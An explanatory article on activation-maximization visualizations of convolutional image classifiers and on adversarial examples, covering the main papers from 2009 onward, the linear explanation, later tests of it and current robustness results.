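# Fooling images, adversarial examples and what visualizations of convolutional networks show

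## Images made to show what a network has learned

An optimized visualization is an image made by repeatedly adjusting pixels so that a chosen part of a neural network responds as strongly as possible. Researchers make these images to find out what a network has learned. The best-known examples come from convolutional neural networks, which process an image by applying small learned filters across the whole of it, layer after layer. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied the technique to a network that sorts photographs into 1000 classes, and presented each resulting image as a picture of what the network had learned about a class. Between 2013 and 2015, other researchers showed that these networks also confidently mislabel photographs with changes too slight for a person to notice, and confidently give familiar labels to patterns that nobody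 recognizes. Much the same procedure produces all three kinds of image, and researchers have disagreed ever since about how much an optimized image reveals.

### From pixels to class scores

A colour photograph enters the network as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. The first layer of a convolutional network has a set of filters, each a small grid of weights. The network moves each filter across the image, and at every position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The sums form a map, or channel, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. The network then sets all negative values to zero, and in some layers it also keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, a step called pooling. The next layer applies new filters to the stack of maps in the same way.

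The filters start as random numbers, and training adjusts them, together with all the other weights, to raise the probability the network assigns to the correct label. Deeper layers learn more complicated features. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, looked at which parts of photographs most strongly activated the channels of one such network. They found corners and edges between colours in the second layer, textures such as mesh in the third, dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole objects such as keyboards in the fifth.

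A few fully connected layers follow the convolutional ones. In these, every unit takes input from every unit of the layer below. (A unit here is one neuron, or one channel of a convolutional layer.) The last layer has one unit per class, and each unit's raw output is the score for its class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The probability it gives a class is the network's confidence in that class.

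Suppose there are only three classes, with scores of 5, 3 and 1. Softmax gives them confidences of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. If the first score rises from 5 to 7, the first confidence rises to 98%. It also rises to 98% if the first score stays at 5 and the other two each fall by 2, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. This matters for how people make class images, because an image can gain confidence for a class when the other classes' scores fall, even if the score for that class doesn't rise.

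Most of the experiments use ImageNet, a collection that held 14,197,122 labelled photographs in 21,841 categories by August 2014 (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). The annual competition described in that paper uses a subset of 1000 categories, with photographs from Flickr and other search engines and a single correct label for each. A variant of the network now called AlexNet won in 2012. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton described AlexNet in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. AlexNet has five convolutional and three fully connected layers, about 650,000 neurons and 60 million weights, and it learned from roughly 1.2 million photographs. In the competition, the variant's top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label is missing from the network's five best guesses, was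 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

MNIST, the other dataset used often in this literature, is much easier. It consists of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton reported that the best error rate on it was under 0.3%, close to human performance.

### Which pixel changes raise a score

A network computes its scores through multiplications, additions and simple cut-offs, so it is possible to calculate how a score would change if any input number changed slightly. The gradient of a class score with respect to the input is the list of these rates of change. If the entry for one pixel's red value is 0.02, raising that value by one raises the score by about 0.02. If the entry is negative, lowering the value raises the score. AlexNet's input is 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, so the list has 150,528 entries. Backpropagation computes all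 of them in a single backward pass through the network. Training uses the same algorithm to find derivatives with respect to the weights and adjust them, but here the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

Simonyan and colleagues explain the gradient by way of the simplest possible classifier, one whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels:

S_c(I) = w_c · I + b_c

A linear classifier gives an image the score w_c · I + b_c for class c, where I is the image written as one long list of numbers, w_c is a list of weights, and b_c is a constant. The gradient of this score with respect to the image is w_c for every image, and a pixel with a large weight strongly affects the score. A deep network's score is not a weighted sum of the pixels, so its gradient differs from image to image and describes only how the score responds to small changes in the image for which it is computed.

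For photographs, the gradient does carry information about the object. Simonyan and colleagues computed the gradient for a photograph's top-scoring class, took the largest absolute value among each pixel's three colours, and used the resulting map to find the object. A colour-based segmentation step then spread the marked area over the rest of the object. In the 2013 ImageNet localization contest, this method had a top-5 error of 46.4%. The winning system's error was 29.9%, but it had been trained on object positions, whereas the Oxford network had been trained only on labels. The group's entry the year before, an older type of system that was trained on positions, had an error of 50.0%. The colour segmentation accounts for some of the 2013 result, but a gradient unrelated to the object could hardly have produced it.

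### Activation maximization

The gradient shows which small change to an image raises a score. Activation maximization makes that change, computes the gradient again at the new image, and repeats. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced and named this procedure in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). They wanted to see what a unit deep inside a network computes. The weights of a first-layer unit can be displayed as an image, but higher units receive their input through several layers of nonlinear functions and have no such direct picture.

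One could of course collect the photographs that activate a unit most. Erhan and colleagues saw two difficulties with that. It is unclear how many photographs to keep or how to combine them, and perhaps only part of each photograph causes the activation. So they dropped the restriction to existing images and searched the whole space of possible ones:

find the image x that maximizes h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

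Here h(x) is the unit's activation, and ‖x‖ is the norm of the image, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. The norm is held fixed because a unit's activation can often grow without limit as the pixel values grow. The search then has to find the best pattern instead of the strongest contrast. For a first-layer unit, that pattern is the filter itself, up to scale. Their justification was that the pattern a unit responds to most "could be a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing".

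The procedure started from an image of random pixels, took a small step along the gradient of the activation, rescaled the image to the average norm of the training images, and repeated these steps until the activation had almost stopped rising. The networks had three hidden layers, none of them convolutional, and were trained without labels. Some were trained on 2.5 million distorted MNIST digits of 28 by 28 pixels, others on 100,000 patches of natural images of 12 by 12 pixels.

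They ran the search from nine random starting images per unit. Their main result, which surprised them, was that most runs for a unit ended in roughly the same pattern, with nearly equal activations. They also fed each unit's pattern back into the network and recorded how all the other units responded. Usually only that unit responded strongly. Some third-layer patterns from the MNIST networks looked like rough digits.

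In the same paper, Erhan and colleagues found that the search no longer settled on a single answer with patches of 20 by 20 pixels. They supposed that it had worked before only because digits and tiny patches are simple. They doubted that anyone could still find a simple picture of a unit in a higher layer as images grew, though they hoped convolutional networks might help. An AlexNet input has 125 times as many pixels as those patches. Zeiler and Fergus later objected that the procedure needs a careful starting point and that a single best image gives no information about a unit's invariances, meaning the changes of position, size or angle that leave its response intact.

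### A face from unlabelled video

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) made the strongest early use of activation maximization in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, because they did not rely only on the picture it produced. They trained a nine-layer network with a billion connections on 10 million unlabelled frames, each from a different YouTube video, using 1,000 machines for three days. The network was not strictly convolutional, because it did not share its local filters across positions. After training, they checked whether any unit had learned to respond to faces.

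To find out, they took 37,000 photographs, 13,026 of them faces and the rest random ImageNet objects, and measured how well each unit separated the two groups with a single threshold on its activation. The best unit classified 81.7% of the photographs correctly. Answering "no face" every time would be correct for 64.8%.

Le and colleagues picked the unit and its threshold on the same photographs they used to report its accuracy, which biases the result upward. But the best unit in the same network before training reached only 67.0%, so this selection explains little of the gain. The best of 100,000 simple linear filters reached 74%. When they removed the frames containing faces from the training data and retrained the network, the best unit fell to 72.5%, no better than a linear filter.

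After this test, Le and colleagues showed what the unit responded to in two ways: the 48 test photographs that activated it most, and an image produced by activation maximization under a fixed norm, in which a face is visible. They used both because the top photographs may reflect noise and the numerical search may get stuck in a local maximum. They concluded that the unit "indeed learns the concept of faces". Its accuracy of 81.7% is well below what a practical face detector would need, and it misclassified nearly 6,800 photographs. The optimized image is still credible, because the test on real pictures had already shown that the unit prefers faces. Le and colleagues also shifted, scaled and turned a small set of faces and found that the unit kept responding. This supplies some of the information about invariance that Zeiler and Fergus found lacking in a single best image.

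### The class images of 2013

Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to a convolutional network trained on ImageNet labels. The network resembled AlexNet, with five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, but was narrower. On the 2013 challenge's validation images, its top-1 error was 39.7% and its top-5 error 17.7%, slightly better than a single AlexNet. Le and colleagues had needed a labelled test set to find which unit corresponded to faces. That step is unnecessary in a supervised network because the last layer has one unit for each class, and each unit's class is known in advance.

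For each class c, they looked for the image that maximizes

S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S_c(I) is the class score and ‖I‖² is the squared L2 norm, the sum of the squares of all the pixel values. The constant λ sets how heavily the search penalizes large values. This penalty does the same job as Erhan's fixed norm, and it is an early, very weak example of what later work calls an image prior, a constraint that keeps the search near natural-looking images. At every step the gradient of the score pushes the image toward the class, and the penalty pulls all pixel values back toward zero.

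For a weighted-sum classifier, the problem has an exact solution. The best image is w_c / 2λ, the class's weights shown as a picture, with λ setting only the contrast. This image clearly shows what the classifier uses. A deep network has no single list of weights for each class. The search for the best image follows a gradient that changes as the image changes, and it ends at a local maximum, as Simonyan and colleagues note.

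The network was trained on photographs with the average training image subtracted, so an input of all zeros represented that average. Simonyan and colleagues started the search from this input, then added the average image back to make the result viewable. Starting from one fixed point gives only one image per class. They do not report repeating the search from other starting points, as Erhan and colleagues had done, so their paper does not show how many different images would have scored as high.

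They maximized the class score rather than the confidence because, as the three-class example above illustrates, a search for confidence can succeed by lowering the scores of other classes. Maximizing the raw score keeps the search on the class in question. They also tried maximizing confidence, but the results were "not visually prominent", which they took as confirmation of their reasoning.

*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), weakens that inference by offering another explanation. The gradient of a softmax confidence contains that confidence as a factor. At a blank starting image, where a class among 1000 may have a confidence near 0.001, the gradient is about a thousand times too small, and the search hardly moves. Maximizing the logarithm of the confidence removes the factor, and Nguyen and colleagues report that it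 works well. Maximizing the raw score also has a drawback. An image that maximizes the score for "hartebeest" is likely to raise the score for "impala" too, since the two antelopes look alike, and the intended class may not end up with the highest score. Such an image may show what hartebeests share with impalas but not how they differ.

### The case for a "notion of the class"

Simonyan and colleagues describe the result as an image "representative of the class in terms of the ConvNet class scoring model", and as depicting "the notion of a class, memorised by a ConvNet". In its strongest form, the argument is that whatever the network has learned about bell peppers is in its weights, which affect its answers only through the scores. The search keeps the weights fixed, starts from an image with no pepper in it, and changes the image to raise the "bell pepper" score. It uses no photograph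 of a pepper, and its penalty depends only on the size of the pixel values, so any shiny green skin that appears must have come from the weights. On this argument, the image stands for the class as a whole because it isn't based on any particular photograph. Simonyan and colleagues also point out that one image can show several aspects of how a class looks.

Nguyen and colleagues argue for synthesizing images rather than collecting photographs. A unit that fires at a picture of a bird on a branch may respond to the bird or to the branch, and one cannot tell which from the photograph alone. The most informative image may not exist in any dataset. There is also a precedent in neuroscience. In the 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel searched for the preferred stimulus of a cell in a cat's visual cortex and found that it was a bar of light at a certain position and angle.

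Erhan's repeated runs and Le's labelled photographs support the argument, but for other networks. Simonyan and colleagues ran neither check on their class images. Their localization result shows that gradients computed at photographs indicate where objects are, but it is not direct evidence about an image that the search has moved far from any photograph.

### Four assumptions

Reading an optimized image as showing what a network has learned about a class requires four assumptions, and most disputes since 2013 have been about one or another of them.

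Using images to show what a network has learned assumes that a high score means recognition. Training on ImageNet adjusts the weights until the network separates 1000 classes, and the network can use any pattern that helps, whether or not a person would call it part of the object. Softmax also divides 100% among the known classes, with no output for "none of these". Adversarial examples and fooling images put the assumption in doubt. Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly and deliberately to make the network answer wrongly. Fooling images are unrecognizable to people, but the network assigns them to a familiar class with high confidence.

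An image shows what a network has learned only if its visible content comes from the network. This is fairly safe to assume for the 2013 images, since a penalty on large pixel values contains no information about peppers or geese. But those images were hard to read, so later work added stronger constraints. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several new ones because earlier ones had given less recognizable pictures. Nguyen and colleagues, who favour the method, acknowledge that with a powerful prior, meaning a strong constraint on what the image can look like, it is unclear whether a feature in the image comes from the network, the prior or both.

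Conclusions drawn from a synthetic image may not hold for photographs, because the search goes wherever the score is highest, and that may be far from anything a camera produces. Erhan and colleagues let pixel values leave the range of real images because keeping them inside it gave worse pictures. Zeiler and Fergus studied a network on photographs directly, sliding a grey square across test images and recording the classifier's output at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if a ball in the same picture remained visible, the top answer became "tennis ball", which an optimized image for "pomeranian" would not have revealed.

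Finally, the unit or class score has to be the right thing to visualize. Le and colleagues searched for a single face unit and found one, but a network may also spread a concept over many units, and a picture of one unit then shows only part of the concept. Zeiler and Fergus also used the grey square on a photograph of a car. The most active channel in the fifth layer responded to the lettering on the car, but the classifier's answer depended most on the wheel.

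## Imperceptible perturbations and the view that classifiers have not learned the concepts

Anyone who reads a class image as a picture of what a network has learned assumes that a high score means recognition. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave a strong reason to doubt this. They took photographs that a network labelled correctly, changed them so slightly that the change was hard to see, and got the network to label them wrongly. They called the altered images adversarial examples. The paper appeared in December 2013, and one of its authors, Dumitru Erhan, had introduced activation maximization four years earlier. (Its other finding was that random combinations of units looked just as meaningful as single units.)

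### The nearest image with a wrong label

Small changes to a photograph don't normally change what it shows. If every pixel in a picture of a car becomes very slightly brighter or darker, it is still a picture of a car, and one would expect a network that recognizes the car to go on recognizing it. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by looking for the nearest image to which a network gives some particular wrong label. Write x for the photograph, as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and l for the wrong label. The problem is to

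find the smallest r such that the network labels x + r as l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

Here r is the list of changes to the pixels, and its size is its L2 norm. The condition on pixel values ensures that the result is still an image a screen can display.

Solving this exactly is too hard for a deep network, so they solved an easier problem:

minimize c|r| + loss(x + r, l), with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

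The loss is the quantity that training reduces. For a softmax classifier it is minus the logarithm of the confidence in l, so it is close to zero when the network is nearly certain of l and large when the network gives l almost no probability. The constant c sets how much the size of the change counts against the gain in confidence. Szegedy and colleagues searched for a value of c at which the network gave the resulting image the label l. They did the minimization with L-BFGS, a standard method that follows the gradient and uses its last few steps to estimate how the gradient is changing. A deep network's loss has many local minima, so the change this method finds is small but may not be the smallest that produces the wrong label.

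The best-known results are for AlexNet. Szegedy and colleagues show photographs that AlexNet labels correctly, each next to an altered copy that it labels "ostrich". They measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel value, which is the square root of the average squared change. Over 64 such examples, the average distortion was 0.006508 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, and they had to multiply the differences by ten to make them visible. They chose the examples at random and didn't discard any.

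Szegedy and colleagues report that the search succeeded for every image they tried on every network they studied, including the billion-connection network in which Le and colleagues had found a face unit. For that network, they trained a car classifier on the features in the last layer, then altered photographs of cars until the classifier no longer recognized them.

### Why random noise does so much less

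Whether a change to an image fools these networks depends far more on its direction, meaning which pixels go up and which go down, than on its size. In the group's experiments on handwritten digits from MNIST, random noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white, made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial changes to the same digits reduced accuracy to 0% with a distortion of about 0.06, roughly a sixteenth as much.

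None of the MNIST classifiers in these measurements was convolutional. They were linear classifiers, fully connected networks with two hidden layers, and one classifier built on an autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce its input). For convolutional networks, the paper gives the AlexNet examples but no comparable error rates.

The linear classifiers were about as easy to fool as the deep networks. The average distortion needed to bring accuracy to zero was 0.062 for a linear classifier with a test error of 7.4%, and 0.058 for a two-layer network with a test error of 1.64%. A strong penalty on large weights raised the distortion needed for a linear classifier to 0.14, but that classifier misclassified a fifth of the test digits.

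### Transfer between networks

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether each perturbation exploits an accident of one network's training, such as its random starting weights, by giving adversarial examples made against one network to others. Examples made against a network with two hidden layers of 200 units also fooled a network with two layers of 100 units on 20.3% of the digits. Examples made against the smaller network fooled the larger one on 6.6%. Random noise with a larger distortion, 0.1, fooled neither.

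These networks had all learned from the same digits. For a harder test, the group split the 60,000 training images into two halves and trained three networks. Networks A and B learned from one half and had different layer sizes. Network C had the same layer sizes as A but learned from the other half. Each network misclassified about 2% of the unaltered test digits. The table gives the share of altered test digits that each network got wrong.

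| Altered digits | Network A | Network B | Network C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest changes that fool A | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Smallest changes that fool B | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Smallest changes that fool C | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Random noise, distortion 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Changes made against A, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Changes made against B, enlarged to 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
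| Changes made against C, enlarged to 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| Random noise, distortion 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At their smallest size, the perturbations transfer poorly to a network trained on different digits. Network C misclassified 5.9% of the examples made against A, compared with 2.4% for noise of about the same size. This is expected because each change is only just large enough to push a digit across A's boundary, and C's boundary will be in a slightly different place. When the same changes are enlarged to 0.1, C misclassifies 43%, while noise still has almost no effect. Directions that cause errors in A therefore often cause errors in C, which never saw A's training images. The cause of these directions must be something the two halves of the data, or the two training procedures, have in common.

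Szegedy and colleagues suggested, without claiming to know, that adversarial examples might be extremely rare, so that a test set almost never contains one, and yet lie close to every image, as the rational numbers lie close to every real number. They also calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet can magnify a change in its input. The limits range from 2.75 for the first layer to 11 for the fifth, and multiplying all eight gives about 790,000 for the whole network. A limit that high allows adversarial examples, but as they point out, it doesn't prove that any exist. It also doesn't explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks.

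### The linear explanation

A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) rejected the view that adversarial examples lie in rare pockets. If the examples occupied scattered, precise locations, two networks trained separately would have little reason to share them. The usual explanation until then had been the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

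Their argument starts from a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels. If η is the list of changes to the image, the score of the altered image is

w · (x + η) = w · x + w · η

so the change in the score is w · η. Now suppose that no pixel value may change by more than a small amount ε. The way to raise the score most is to add ε wherever the weight is positive and subtract ε wherever it is negative:

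η = ε sign(w)

Every input then contributes ε times the size of its weight. If there are n inputs and the average size of a weight is m, the score rises by ε · m · n. The limit ε on each pixel doesn't depend on the number of pixels, but the change in the score grows in proportion to n. In a large image, many changes that are each too small to see can add up to a large change in the score.

Suppose a linear classifier has 150,528 inputs, as AlexNet does, and weights of magnitude 0.01. If each input changes by 0.007, with the same sign as its weight, the score moves by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.007, or about 10.5. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically moves by √150,528 × 0.01 × 0.007, or about 0.03. The matched change moves the score nearly 400 times as far, although each input changes by the same amount in both cases.

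In the earlier example of three classes with scores of 5, 3 and 1, adding 10.5 to the lowest score raises that class's confidence from 1.6% to 99.8%, while adding 0.03 leaves it at 1.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues used the step of 0.007 on GoogLeNet, another convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Once pixel values are converted for that network, this step corresponds to the smallest difference that an 8-bit image file can record. With the 784 inputs of an MNIST digit, the same weights and step would move the score by only about 0.05, which fits with the much larger perturbations needed in the MNIST experiments.

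### The fast gradient sign method

To apply this to a deep network, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed to treat it as linear around a given photograph and use the gradient in place of the weights:

η = ε sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the training loss for the correct label y, θ is the network's weights, and ∇ₓ J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. They called this the fast gradient sign method. It moves the image away from its correct label and needs only one backward pass through the network, whereas L-BFGS needs many. For a classifier that chooses between two classes with a single weighted sum, no other change within the same limit raises the loss more. One such classifier, which distinguished 3s from 7s, had an error rate of 1.6% that rose to 99% with ε = 0.25.

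They tried the method on three other classifiers. On MNIST, again with ε = 0.25, a softmax classifier without hidden layers misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network, in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4% with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of the images altered with ε = 0.1 and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. A change of 0.25 is visible on MNIST, but the pixels there are essentially either ink or no ink, and people can easily read the altered digits.

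Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such a crude method as evidence for linearity. When they increased ε for an image of a 4, the network's ten class scores changed almost linearly, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε, as one would expect if adversarial examples fill broad regions. Such regions would also explain transfer, since a perturbation made against one network fools another if it is large enough and points roughly along the other network's gradient too.

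Different networks often give an adversarial example the same wrong label. Goodfellow and his colleagues suggested that this happens because networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier that one would learn from the same data. To test this, they made adversarial examples against a maxout network and gave them to a linear softmax classifier and to a radial basis function network, which is far from linear because its units respond only close to particular points. Among the examples that both the maxout network and the softmax classifier got wrong, the two gave the same label 84.6% of the time. The corresponding figure for the radial basis function network was 54.3%. This difference fits their hypothesis, although they say that linearity doesn't account for all the shared mistakes.

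The radial basis function network misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary test digits. Networks of this kind don't generalize well, however, and attempts to build deeper ones that resisted perturbation ended with high errors on the training set. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that researchers had chosen fairly linear models, which are easy to train but also easy to fool. Averaging the predictions of twelve maxout networks barely helped, as the error on adversarial examples made against the whole group was still 91.1%.

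### The "Potemkin village"

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded from these results that even classifiers with excellent test results "are not learning the true underlying concepts that determine the correct output label". They compared such a classifier to a Potemkin village, a façade that looks like a real village from the road, because it works on naturally occurring images but fails on inputs that natural data would almost never contain. On this view, a high score for a class shows only that an image has whatever the network uses to separate its training classes, and isn't evidence that the network has learned the concept the class is named after.

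The confidence figures support this view more than the error rates do. If a network had learned what makes a digit a 4, one would expect it to be less certain about an image that lacks those features. The maxout network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. The transfer of adversarial examples between networks also supports the view, because a fault shared by separately trained networks comes from this kind of training.

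A façade is a poor comparison, however, for a network that labels photographs it has never seen. AlexNet could not have achieved its results in the ImageNet competition without learning something that holds beyond the training set. The experiments support the claim that these networks have not learned the true concept, but not the much stronger claim that they have learned nothing about the object. How much weight the weaker claim deserves depends on what we require of a concept. None of these networks has the concept of an ostrich if that requires the right answer for every image a person would find obvious, but some come fairly close if it only requires sorting photographs reliably.

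We also don't know whether people would pass the same test. Szegedy and colleagues used the network's gradients to make adversarial examples, and nobody can compute those for a person's visual system. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2015 suggestion by the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte that each biological visual system may have its own weaknesses, which remain hidden because experimenters can't search for them in an individual. This doesn't excuse the networks' errors, since the perturbations that cause them demonstrably don't fool people. But the absence of known adversarial examples for a person is weak evidence that none exist.

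### One procedure for both kinds of image

The adversarial results bear directly on the class images of Simonyan and colleagues, because both come from nearly the same search. Each search follows a gradient toward a chosen class and penalizes the size of the change to the starting image. Simonyan and colleagues start from the average training image and get patterns in which a person can make out parts of an object. Szegedy and colleagues start from a photograph and get an image that looks unchanged but that the network classifies as an ostrich.

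For a linear classifier, the class image and the adversarial perturbation are exactly related. The class image shows the class's weights w_c, and the change that most raises the class's score within the limit ε is ε sign(w_c). Goodfellow and colleagues show both the weights and their signs for a classifier that separates 3s from 7s, and note that a person would not readily see what the perturbation has to do with 3s and 7s. An image can therefore show exactly what raises a classifier's score without showing anything a person would call a 3.

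The searches differ in that Simonyan and colleagues raised the raw class score, while Szegedy and colleagues raised the confidence. The altered photographs therefore need not have ostrich scores as high as those of a class image. But the ostrich score must still exceed the other 999 class scores, and it does so without any visible trace of an ostrich in the photograph.

Suppose a class image for "bell pepper" contains shiny green skin and has a very high score. The green skin probably contributes to the score, but small changes spread over all the pixels, which nobody would notice, may contribute as well. Adversarial examples show that such changes can be enough to decide a label by themselves. We therefore can't tell from looking at the image how much of the score comes from the green skin. We have to measure something else, such as how the network responds to photographs with and without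 green skin, much as Le and colleagues did for their face unit.

### Later tests of the linear explanation

Most networks in this literature are piecewise linear. Their units set negative values to zero or pick the largest of several values, which divides the space of possible images into regions where the network computes one exactly linear function. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) presents an algorithm that finds every such region along a straight line between two images. Sotoudeh and Thakur used it to check whether a photograph and its fast-gradient-sign copy lie in the same region, as the strictest form of the linear explanation implies.

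Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the line from an image to its adversarial copy crossed many linear regions, usually more than a line of the same length in a random direction. For ordinarily trained networks, the median ratio they report was 1.36, though for a quarter of the lines it was 0.99 or less. The linear explanation might still hold if neighbouring regions had nearly the same slope, so they also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line. The average error was over 250%. They concluded that they had falsified the assumption behind the explanation.

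That conclusion is sound for the strict version, but probably too strong for the version that matters. The gradient has thousands of components, and the change in the loss along a line depends only on the component in that line's direction. The others can vary a lot from region to region while the loss keeps climbing at much the same rate. The fast gradient sign method requires only that a step in the chosen direction raises the loss roughly as the initial gradient predicts, and the error rates show that it often does. Still, the finding weakens the claim that networks behave like a single linear classifier near a photograph.

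Sotoudeh and Thakur also examined networks trained to resist perturbations and found up to five times fewer regions along the same lines. The networks that were harder to fool were more linear, which fits less well with the idea that networks are "too linear". The formula ε · m · n suggests how to reconcile this with the original argument. Small changes to many inputs add up in a linear function, but they add up to enough to change a label only when the weights are large for the number of inputs. A network can therefore be very nearly linear around a photograph and still resist perturbations if its slope there is small.

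Mathematical proofs have since supported a more modest version of the explanation. In *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, Montanari and Wu (2022) studied fully connected networks with random weights, as before training, and a single output whose sign is the answer. They proved that as the number of inputs d grows, one step of suitable length along the gradient flips the sign with a probability that approaches 1, while the step becomes vanishingly small compared with the input.

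Suppose the output is roughly a weighted sum b · x, and the input x has length √d. For most inputs the terms of the sum partly cancel, so the output is only about as large as the length of b. A step of length 1 in the direction of b changes the output by that same amount, so a step of about length 1 is enough to reverse the answer. AlexNet takes 150,528 input values, so √d is 388 and the step is about a quarter of one percent of the input's length. Earlier proofs had shown that the network is approximately linear everywhere around the input, but only for layers of limited width. Montanari and Wu showed linearity along the gradient direction alone, but for any width.

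A network with random weights has learned nothing, yet it has adversarial examples. So their existence in a trained network doesn't show that training taught it the wrong concept. They seem to be there from the start, and ordinary training doesn't remove them. This weakens the Potemkin argument somewhat, but it doesn't explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Two networks with independent random weights have unrelated gradients, so a perturbation made against one should have no particular effect on the other. The directions that trained networks share must therefore come from the task or the data, which leaves room for the competing explanation that networks use patterns that are real but easily disturbed. Proofs that adversarial examples exist are scarcer for trained networks. Montanari and Wu cite one for networks with two layers, but it covers at most √d training examples,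 where d is the input dimension. For AlexNet's input size that would be 388 images, and AlexNet was trained on 1.2 million.

### How robust classifiers are now

The main defence is adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples made against it during training. Szegedy and colleagues had tried a version of it, and the fast gradient sign method made it possible with little computation. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on equal parts of the ordinary loss and the loss on altered digits, recomputing the alterations as the weights changed. The error on adversarial digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training with random noise instead left it at 86.2% or higher. The adversarially trained network's average confidence in its mistakes was still 81.4%, and they had tested it only with the one-step fast gradient sign method. Later work trains against stronger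 searches that take several steps.

Researchers today usually measure robustness with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attack methods. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still labels correctly when AutoAttack may change each pixel value by up to a stated limit. Limits of 4/255 and 8/255 mean four and eight steps in the pixel values of an ordinary image file. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers, uses this measure. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 186 models in the ranking with ordinary ones.

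| Classifier | Test images and limit | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinarily trained network | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Adversarially trained network from 2018 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Most robust in the ranking | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| Most robust in the ranking | CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| Most robust in the ranking | ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

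The best ImageNet model misclassifies about a fifth of the images it would otherwise get right when an attack can change each pixel value by at most four steps. The average robust ImageNet model does considerably worse, with 46.69% accuracy under attack.

Robustness also reduces accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel found that the 30 robust ImageNet models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a closely related design, and up to 20.5 points less accurate. The newest model in the ranking dates from 2024, so there may be better ones. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy also seems to have a ceiling. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which it levelled off near 90% as models and datasets grew. Part of the reason was that some of the altered images fool people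 too, and no longer have a clear right answer.

These networks were specially trained, and scale alone does not seem to protect ordinary ones from tiny perturbations. CLIP, a widely used model that learned to match images with captions from hundreds of millions of pairs, can fail when no pixel value changes by more than 1/255, according to the survey *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025). Larger models do better against visible changes. Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 image models on masks, colour changes, pasted objects, corrupted photographs and artistic renditions, and measured the share of correctly labelled images that each model got wrong after such a change. This share was 10.3% for the best model, and it was on average about 13 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in parameters. Six people who labelled masked images in ten classes were right more than 93% of the time at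 every level of difficulty, while most of the five models given the same task did much worse even with the faintest mask.

Even classifiers that resist adversarial examples can disagree with people about what an image shows, which suggests that they have not learned the concepts. Reznik and colleagues tested four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers, with robust accuracies between 42.2% and 62.3%. They used an image generator to produce 1,008 images that two of the classifiers labelled differently, for example as a lion and as a race car, both with high probability. Sixty people then chose between the same two labels, ten people for each image. Each classifier agreed with people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. A person's choice matched the majority choice of the other participants 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

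The average agreement of about 50% is a result of the design, because two classifiers disagree about every image and each person's choice must match exactly one of them. One of the four classifiers could still have agreed with people consistently, but none did. Reznik and colleagues simulated such a classifier and found that it would have agreed with people 85.5% to 87.9% of the time. So none of the four is close to the human category boundaries.

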